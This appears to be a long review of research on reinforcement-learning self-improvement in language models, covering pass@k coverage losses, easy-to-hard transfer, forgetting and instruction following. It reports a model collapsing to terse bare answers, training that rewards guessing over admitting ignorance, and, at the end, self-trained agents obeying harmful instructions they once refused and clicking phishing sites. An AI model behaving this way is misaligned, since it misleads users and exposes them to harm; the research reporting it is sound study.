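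These findings are correlations. Suppressing the features might have made the model worse, or something else, such as shorter answers with fewer reasoning words, might have caused both changes. The autoencoder also learned its features from the copy of the model trained on all the problems, so it may miss new kinds of reasoning in the other copies.

As a partial test, the researchers used the features to guide training, which raised the smaller model's average score to 38.4%. The paper gives two averages for ordinary training on all the problems, 36.7% and 37.6%, so the improvement is only 1.7 or 0.8 points, and the two averages themselves differ by 0.9 points.

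### Training on a single problem

The study's most direct evidence comes from training separate copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem each. With only one problem in training, any real change on the others must be a side effect. The base model scored 64.0% on MATH-500. The scores after training were:

| Training problem | Number of copies | Range of MATH-500 scores |
|---|---|---|
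| Easy | 10 | 65.0–68.6% |
| Medium | 10 | 64.6–72.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 48.0–71.4% |

Three of the hard problems never earned a reward, and the copies of the model trained on them barely changed. Each of the other seven copies learned its problem. Four of them ended above the base model on MATH-500, and three ended below it, at 61.8%, 59.2% and 48.0%. The drop to 61.8% could be chance, but the drop to 48.0% is equivalent to losing 80 of the 500 test problems. The best result came from a "hard" problem that the model already solved about 43% of the time at the start of training, so it was probably labelled hard because of eight unlucky attempts.

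In one case, the model learned to answer a geometry question with just the number 40, which passed the check because it was right. This habit spread to many other problems. Over 58 steps, the average length of the model's answers to other problems fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped.

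Some problems look hard only because their reference answers are wrong. One of the paper's examples asks for the cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days, when four of each day's pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7.00 each. The total is $574, but the reference answer is 41, the cost of a single day. A model that reasons correctly is marked wrong every time, and training rewards it only when it leaves out the last step.

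## Does training shrink the set of problems a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it also lets a model solve problems that the base model never could. The study compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts on some problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

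Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce but narrows the range of problems the model can solve at all. Other researchers dispute both claims.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes their pass rates from 0.5 and 0.05 to 0.9 and 0.001. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
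|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 45% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 56% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 99% |

The trained model scores higher with one or two attempts and lower with three or more. With 128 attempts, it almost always solves the first problem but has only a 12% chance of solving the second.

The last row shows that the model can still solve the second problem if it gets enough attempts, although correct answers became fifty times rarer. Whether a model has "lost" a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. The example doesn't show why the pass rate on the second problem fell, but interference from training on other problems is one likely cause.

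### How large the losses are

Yue and colleagues followed the change over time by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. On 821 other problems from the same collection, the scores in per cent were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when coverage barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4. The total loss is about 43 problems.

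Coverage doesn't always fall early in training. The researchers also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, using GRPO's scores from step 150. Three had a pass@256 on these test problems equal to or slightly above the base model's, with a range of 67.0% to 69.7%.

Lists of individual problems show the same imbalance. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one problem that its base model had not, but failed four that its base model had solved.

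By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. With suitable training data, a model of this size can therefore solve more problems than the base model does.

### Do lucky guesses explain the result?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up with trained ones at large k (many attempts per problem) partly because they reach right answers through faulty reasoning.

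To test this, they counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model also soon found solutions with correct reasoning. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

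Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky guesses matter most. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

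Lucky guesses therefore probably exaggerate the loss on AIME, but they can't account for all of it. The stricter measure may also favour trained models, because the judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. A base model that skips steps can fail even when its method is right.

### What longer training adds

Another objection is that most experiments end too soon. The team behind ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that training often stops after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to discover new strategies (summarised by Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*). ProRL keeps a 1.5-billion-parameter model exploring for longer, partly by periodically resetting the reference model used in the KL penalty. The team reported new successes on puzzles where the starting model did badly.

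Four of ProRL's authors later took part in a more detailed test. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave the starting model and the trained models thousands of attempts per question on most benchmarks. They then recorded which questions each model had solved at least once. For the second version of ProRL, the counts were:

| Questions | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
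|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

After training, the model could solve 48 new questions but could no longer solve 175 that it could solve before, a difference too large to be due to chance. Larger models lost fewer questions. One with 14 billion parameters gained 16 and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

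The starting model already solved 91% of the mathematics questions, so it had many more to lose than to gain, which partly explains the totals. After training, the model failed 4.4% of the questions it had previously solved and solved 6.6% of those it had previously failed. Losses were far more numerous even though the rate of gain was slightly higher. In other subjects, the model lost 9.8% of the questions it had solved and gained 5.5% of those it had failed.

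The effect also varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, so training only made success more reliable. On a leg-counting task, first-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 40% to 30%. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Prolonged training can therefore enable a model to solve new problems even as the overall share it can solve shrinks.

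### Starting from no successes

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of expansion. The researchers based programming puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so a model could not have seen solutions in it before. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours.

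Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles in this family, with 128 attempts at each, so its average pass rate is almost certainly below 0.05%. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress, as expected when every rollout fails.

The researchers then rewarded each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. This partial credit gave the model a better starting point, but it soon stopped helping, and fully correct programs were still very rare. After the researchers switched back to the right-or-wrong reward, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly and eventually reached nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

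Lucky guessing is not a plausible explanation, because each program had to pass every test. The model also learned from its own programs, without solutions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to solve problems that were practically out of its reach. But the method needs a check that can give partial credit, and it failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a fully correct program. Success on one narrow family also doesn't show how training affects coverage elsewhere.

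Outside help can also expand coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen what it has learned. The gains don't come from the model's own outputs alone.

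### Does expansion follow shrinkage?

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training has two stages. The model first concentrates on good answers it already samples often, which can reduce coverage. Once those answers can't become much more likely, training begins to raise the probability of better answers that the model rarely samples.

Their mathematical example has three possible answers: a common one with some reward, a rare one with more, and a common wrong one with none. Each answer's score, which determines its probability, changes in proportion to

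probability × (reward − average reward).

Suppose a common good answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.50, a rare better answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and a third answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.49. The average reward is 0.26, so the common answer gets a push of 0.12 and the rare one only 0.007. If the common answer later reaches a probability of 0.98 and the other two are each at 0.01, the average reward is 0.50. The common answer then gets no push, while the rare one still gets 0.005 and begins to replace it.

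The second stage depends on the rare answer earning a higher reward. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, two correct answers both earn 1, so the more common one always gets the larger update and the rare one never catches up. Yao and colleagues respond that other terms in the update can make the effective rewards differ. Even so, switching from one correct answer to another doesn't increase coverage, because the model could already solve the problem.

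Measurements during training give little support for this order of events. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, coverage kept falling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tracked another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, and its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 to 5, while the number of lost problems rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose midway through training by a net gain of only one problem each, then fell below its starting level.

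These runs may have been too short to reach a second stage. The sudden improvement on the Manufactoria puzzles came only after hundreds of steps with almost no success. In ProRL, though, longer training enabled the model to solve some additional problems but did not restore overall coverage.

Short training runs don't always reduce coverage. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, pass@256 stayed the same on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, and rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of two problems.

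### Which problems drop out

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) proposes another explanation, based on which problems a model loses. Zhou uses the term "pass@k inversion" for a rise in pass@1 that comes with a fall in pass@k at large k, and locates the loss in "boundary" problems, which the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated attempts to find a correct answer. Zhou defines these as problems with pass rates between about 0.2% and 10%.

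In Zhou's account, when the base model rarely solves a problem, many groups of rollouts contain no correct answer to reinforce, and updates from other problems can make correct answers even rarer. The model may then stop finding them before it has learned from them. Problems with high pass rates get regular reinforcement, and the base model has no coverage to lose on problems it never solves.

This account is plausible, but Zhou's figures support it only weakly. They come from one model, and some conflict. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but only 201 problems of all kinds, which can't both be true of the same test set. On two benchmarks, Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also exactly match those of Yue and colleagues, even though Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates and Yue and colleagues'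 scores are from step 150.

Yue and colleagues' count of Minerva problems by pass rate is better evidence. After training, fewer problems had low but non-zero pass rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, while more had pass rates near 1 and more had a pass rate of 0. This suggests that the model came to solve some of its rarely solved problems reliably and stopped solving others. But the counts don't track individual problems, so they can't show how each one's pass rate changed.

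### The frontier record in mathematics

The controlled experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest systems have since made rapid progress on much harder problems. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

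This record shows that current training as a whole doesn't impose a fixed limit on the hard problems models can solve. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from models learning from their own outputs, because the systems also gained from larger scale, new data and other methods.

Rising frontier scores don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who compare each trained model with its own base model. If every new base model covers more problems than the last, frontier scores can keep rising even if reinforcement learning slightly narrows the coverage of each one. To test this at the frontier, researchers would have to give GPT-6 Astra and its base model the same problems and the same large number of attempts.

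Harder tests still leave much room for improvement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a lucky final answer gets no credit. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures (3%), and the other four systems tested resolved none.

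## Does progress on easy problems carry over to harder ones?

A drift towards easy problems does little harm if practice on them also makes a model better at hard ones. Researchers call this effect easy-to-hard generalisation. They disagree about how common it is, partly because they use different baselines. Some compare a model's score on hard problems after practice on easy ones with its score before training, while others compare it with the score of a model that practised on hard problems.

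### Easy examples, hard tests

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples to learn from. Their measure is

supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U),

where U is the accuracy on hard questions with no examples, E the accuracy after easy examples, and H the accuracy after hard ones. If U is 40%, E is 48% and H is 50%, easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

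For Llama-2-70B, easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on school science, college-level science and mathematics, yes-or-no trivia, and GSM8K. On GSM8K, the easy examples took two or three steps to solve and the hard test questions took six to eleven. Transfer was weaker when the training and test levels were further apart. On college-level questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

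In their main experiments, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and so can't cause interference. When they did train parameters, they used only 160 examples. They conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. A self-improvement loop trains on thousands of answers over several rounds, so their results may not extend to it. Their measure also leaves out easy test questions, so a model could recover the whole gap and still improve far more on easy questions than on hard ones.

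### One difficulty level at a time

Kordi and colleagues found much less transfer when they trained models on one narrow range of difficulty. They ranked questions by difficulty using item response theory, which in its simplest form assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), so a model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability and a 27% chance on one that is one unit harder.

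The researchers split each of their six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained a separate copy of a model on each group, using the supplied answers, and tested it on the other nine groups. They used seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. In some cases the model did worse than before training. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-14B did well on groups of similar difficulty but much less well on the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. Gains spread more widely on GSM8K, but only for the Qwen models.

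Small differences between groups in this study could be due to chance. A tenth of ARC, the school science set that Hase and colleagues also used, is only 117 questions. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on that many questions is almost 3 percentage points. The hardest groups may also contain questions with wrong reference answers, and training on those could explain some of the losses.

Differences in method may help explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Hase and colleagues mostly sorted questions by human measures such as school grade, which often don't match what models find hard, so their easy examples probably included many that were hard for the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found good transfer with a difficulty measure based on models. Another difference is that Llama-2-70B had not been through instruction training, while all seven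 of Kordi and colleagues' models had. Instruction training may have left less hidden knowledge for easy examples to bring out.

### From 16-digit sums to 100-digit sums

Neither study trained a model on its own answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) did, in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, and found that progress on short additions carried over to much longer ones. They first trained a transformer with only 14 million parameters on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. (The abstract gives the starting point as 10 digits.) In each later round, the model answered 50,000 additions that were one digit longer, then trained on its answers along with the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although no one had checked its answers to the longer sums.

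The loop depends on small increases in difficulty. A model that has mastered 16-digit sums already gets most 17-digit sums right, so its own answers are good training data for the next length. Those answers have to be very accurate, because errors in one round make the next round's answers worse, a build-up that Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". If each of the 84 steps from 16 to 100 digits kept 99% of the previous accuracy, the final accuracy would be 43%.

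In reversed addition, the model writes the ones digit first, and its answers were accurate enough to train on without a filter. Ordinary addition is harder for a transformer, and accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Most wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a model that started from sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

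Multiplication needed smaller steps and a stronger filter. Going straight from five-digit by five-digit problems to six by six worked poorly, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. They also trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the training data for five-by-six problems from 31% to 93.3%. Without filters, accuracy on six-by-six problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds, but with both filters it was nearly perfect. By round 31, the model trained with both filters could multiply nine-digit numbers.

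This loop avoided the drift to easy problems by drawing half of each round's training examples from the newest and longest problems. The researchers could also generate unlimited problems of any length, which is rarely possible for other kinds of tasks.

### From small puzzles to larger ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested transfer without gradually making the training problems harder. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. They trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight.

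The model generated answers, judged them itself and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with DPO. For comparison, the researchers also ran rounds that used the correct solutions as the check. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best-scoring settings for the self-checked runs:

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
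| One round, self-checked | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 |
| Three rounds, self-checked | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 |
| One round, true solutions | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 |
| One self-checked round, then true solutions | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 |
| The same, but with 4–5 people in the second round | 80.8 | 60.9 | 29.8 |

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on easy problems improved performance on harder ones substantially. Three self-checked rounds on the smallest puzzles nearly doubled accuracy on the largest. Group disparity between the smallest and largest puzzles fell from 0.83 to 0.74, although the accuracy gap widened from 51.7 to 55.5 percentage points. The researchers stress the difference between self-checked training and training on true solutions, and conclude that a model's own feedback doesn't reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

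In the last two rows, a second round of practice on puzzles with four or five people did not help more on the largest puzzles than a second round on puzzles with two or three. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding, and here the model was learning from its own answers.

The researchers also report that pass@32 barely rose over the three self-checked rounds, from 78.0% to 78.8%, and infer that the model mainly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. However, this measure is less informative because the model can succeed by guessing. A random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of solving a six-person puzzle, and 32 random guesses per puzzle would solve about 60% of the puzzles across all sizes.

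### A theory of when the loop sustains itself

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* derives conditions under which repeated rounds should help. Its basic setup is rejection fine-tuning with one attempt at each of n questions per round.

If the current accuracy is V, about nV answers pass the check. The error from fitting a model to a limited number of examples shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, here 1/√(nV). Leaving out a small correction for chance, this gives, with high probability,

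next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − K/√V.

K is a constant that halves when n quadruples, and γ is the share of questions that are exceptionally hard for the model. A better model has more answers accepted, which reduces the fitting error and raises the guarantee for the next round.

Suppose γ is 0 and K is 0.3. If a model starts at 30% accuracy, the formula guarantees at least 45% after one round, 55% after two and 60% after three, and the guarantee levels off at about 62%. If the model starts at 8%, the formula guarantees nothing, because so few answers pass the check. A model that starts at 70% is guaranteed only 64%, which is below its starting point. Improvement is guaranteed only for starting accuracies between about 12% and 62%. With four times as many questions, that range widens to between 2% and 84%.

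These guarantees are lower bounds, so a model outside the range may still improve, and a model inside it may do much better than the bound. The proof assumes that training finds the best-fitting model among a finite set of candidates, and that one of those candidates exactly reproduces the distribution of accepted answers.

Another assumption, which matters more for hard problems, is that for all but a share γ of the questions, the pass rate is at least some fixed fraction of the average accuracy. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems half the time and almost never solves the other 40, γ has to be 0.4, and the guaranteed accuracy can't exceed 60%. The theory therefore explains how average accuracy can keep rising but treats the hardest problems as exceptions.

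Experiments with real models broadly fit the predicted range. Over three rounds on the easiest parts of DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated exercises, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 18.9% to 36.1%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. On GSM8K, the same Llama model went from 3.0% to 2.7%. The GSM8K scores must partly reflect the test setup, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at only 18.1% in this study, while Qi and colleagues measured 90.2% for the same model.

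### Does it help to start with the easy levels?

The same theory compares training on an equal mixture of all difficulty levels in every round with starting at the easiest level and moving up one level per round. Starting with easy questions gets more answers accepted in the first round, which improves the next model and so helps it with the next level.

The staged order has the better guarantee when neighbouring levels differ moderately in difficulty. If they are almost equally hard, the order makes little difference. If they are far apart, the model produces too few correct answers at the next level to learn from. Staging also needs enough questions per round, and its advantage shrinks sharply as that number approaches a critical minimum, which was usually between 2,000 and 3,000 in an experiment on finding shortest paths in networks.

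However, the theory assumes transfer between levels instead of deriving it. It requires the ratio of accuracies on neighbouring levels to stay within fixed limits for every model that training might produce. If accuracy on the easier level can never be more than 1.3 times accuracy on the next, a model that reaches 91% on the easier level must score at least 70% on the next. The assumption therefore rules out models that improve only on easy problems. Also, a higher lower bound on accuracy for staged training doesn't prove that its actual accuracy will be higher.

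The researchers tested the prediction with Qwen3-8B on ten types of DeepMind Mathematics exercise, comparing equal mixing, full staging and blends of the two. A blend did best on nine of the ten, although some of its advantages were smaller than the standard error. Its largest advantage was 17 points, on adding and subtracting several numbers. Full staging did worse than equal mixing on four of the ten, including a loss of 6.6 points on finding the nearest whole-number root.

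### How a mixture can order itself

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives transfer between difficulty levels for a much simpler model. Each problem gives a starting state and L instructions, which the model must apply in order. It can already carry out a single instruction, so it only has to learn which one to use at each step. It gets a reward only if the final state is right.

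When L is large, training on long problems alone makes almost no progress, because a nearly random model gets an extremely weak learning signal from the final answer. Adding shorter problems solves this. The model learns the short ones first, and the skill it gains lets it learn longer ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because no one sets the order.

The spacing of the lengths determines how smoothly this works. The model's attention layer divides a fixed total weight among the L instructions. Suppose the correct instruction gets 90% of the weight in a ten-step problem and the other nine share the rest equally. With the same learned preferences, the correct instruction would get 81% in a 20-step problem but only 7.5% in a 1,000-step problem. Mastering ten-step problems therefore brings the model close to solving 20-step problems but hardly helps with 1,000-step ones.

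If each length is a modest multiple of the last, the proof shows that the model progresses from one length to the next without long delays. If the lengths are very far apart, the model masters one, then has almost no success on the next for a long time before improving abruptly. In experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths, closely spaced lengths similarly gave steady progress, while widely spaced ones led to long delays or no progress on the longer numbers.

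The theory leaves out most ways transfer could fail because it assumes that every problem uses the same skill, that the model already has the component steps, and that what helps with short problems also helps with long ones.

### When transfer is likely

Transfer is much more likely when easy and hard problems share a method. Adding longer numbers repeats the same operation more times, and larger Knights and Knaves puzzles use the same kind of deduction. But a hard exam question may depend on a fact or idea that no easier question contains. This may be why transfer was so limited on MMLU-Pro, and why Qu and colleagues found that adding easier mathematics problems slowed progress on hard ones.

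The model also needs to solve some problems at the next level already. Lee and colleagues' loop didn't work on multiplication when the model didn't write out its steps, because the model was poor at even slightly longer problems. In Qi and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 1B trained with true solutions improved from 20.9% to 32.6% on puzzles with two or three people and from 4.9% to 10.0% on those with four or five. On the largest puzzles, it stayed at about 1%, the same as random guessing.

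The check on answers must also stay reliable as problems get harder. Before training, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of 50 correct puzzle solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, barely better than chance. The 12-billion-parameter version did much better when it could criticise and revise its answers. Its accuracy on the largest puzzles rose from 24.4% to 27.5%, about the same as with true solutions. Judging may also transfer to harder problems better than solving does. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on human-supplied solutions from only levels 1 to 3 of MATH, then used it to guide training on harder problems. The resulting model could outperform models trained on answers from all five levels.

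Finally, the training set needs problems at intermediate levels, and the model has to keep learning from them as it improves. A loop that keeps collecting answers to problems the model has already mastered instead concentrates training on easy problems. Transfer is therefore a good reason not to worry about easy practice in long arithmetic or logic puzzles, but a weak one for mixed sets of exam questions. Competition mathematics probably lies in between, because routine algebra appears at every level but many of the hardest problems also need an idea that easier ones never use.

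## How does improvement in one skill weaken another?

Training a model on mathematics can make it worse at following instructions, admitting ignorance or refusing harmful requests. There are three main ways this can happen:

- **Conflicting gradients:** an update that improves one skill also makes good answers in another less likely.
- **Unequal update sizes:** one skill produces much larger updates than another, so it has more influence on the shared parameters.
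- **Neglect:** the training data doesn't exercise a skill, so nothing repairs the damage that other updates do to it.

These causes can combine. In the two-parameter example, problems A and B had conflicting gradients of equal length, and both improved when the model trained on them together. Suppose A's gradient were 5.7 times as long. With the same learning rate of 0.1, the log-probability of B's answer would rise by 0.1 from B's own update and fall by 0.34 from A's, a net fall of 0.24. If B were missing from the data, it would fall by the full 0.34. If the gradients were perpendicular, A's larger update would not hurt B directly.

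### When "I don't know" never earns a reward

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Afterward, all four wrote "I don't know" less often when a question had no definite answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 30% of the time before this training and 8% after.

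The researchers made more questions of this kind by having the model o3-mini alter solvable problems. In one problem, someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The original says the run starts at 1, so the erased number is 7. The altered version omits that detail, so the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

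The model became less likely to say "I don't know" partly because it had no practice, since every problem in ordinary training had an answer. The reward also discouraged it from saying so. "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scored higher on average.

When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the same model's rate rose to 85%. The caution it learned in mathematics carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where the rate reached 99%, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on AMC 2023, and stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The smallest model's behavior hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

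Some of the lost accuracy may come from too much caution. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, only 87% of the problems that o3-mini had altered were really unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for giving up on a solvable problem. The factual test can't detect excess caution because it contains only unanswerable questions.

### Better mathematics, worse instruction following

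*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) measured instruction following with mathematics problems that came with up to three extra requirements for the answer. The table gives the share of answers that met every requirement, followed by average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 / 13.59 | 9.76 / 20.68 |
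| Supervised, on solutions from QwQ-32B | 7.86 / 23.10 | 8.09 / 29.11 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 7.62 / 32.82 | 8.57 / 40.65 |
| GRPO only | 10.48 / 28.39 | 7.85 / 32.61 |
| GRPO only, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52 / 24.80 | 7.86 / 32.66 |

Every kind of training made the models better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's losses were substantial, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed so few instructions before training that its losses were only a handful of answers.

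Longer reasoning probably explains part of the decline. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met every requirement 19.05% of the time and averaged 28.73% on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, it met every requirement only 14.29% of the time, but its mathematics average rose to 39.82%.

In another test, the researchers repeated the requirements at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it gave its answer. Without further training, Qwen3-32B's rate of meeting all the requirements rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could therefore follow many of the instructions it had been failing to follow. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which tested 15 models, likewise found that reasoning before answering can make models worse at following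 instructions. A lower instruction-following score after training may therefore reflect longer reasoning, even if training did no lasting damage to the skill.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and on models that control robots. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the base model, measured as the KL divergence between the two on the new task.

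An example shows why the methods differ. Suppose a base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. On-policy training reinforces the correct answers the model samples, which are mostly A. A model that always gives A has a KL divergence of about 1.2 from the base model. Supervised training on a data set that contains only B pushes the model towards always giving B, which would raise the divergence to about 4.6. By the same reasoning, rejection fine-tuning on a model's own fresh answers should cause less forgetting than training on another model's solutions.

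The instruction-following results only partly fit this. GRPO alone preserved more of Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following than supervised training did, and improved its mathematics more, but it had no such advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning can also still cause forgetting, since the models that stopped writing "I don't know" were trained with it.

### Safety after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether models stay safe when they train on tasks they generate themselves. Some of the models came from Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Another was a 70-billion-parameter model that had trained on planning tasks in generated environments. All scored lower on safety benchmarks than before self-training. In a 200-step run of Absolute-Zero, tested every 10 steps,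 safety scores drifted downwards throughout.

A separate agent learned to operate a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks. It began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it clicked on phishing sites it used to avoid.

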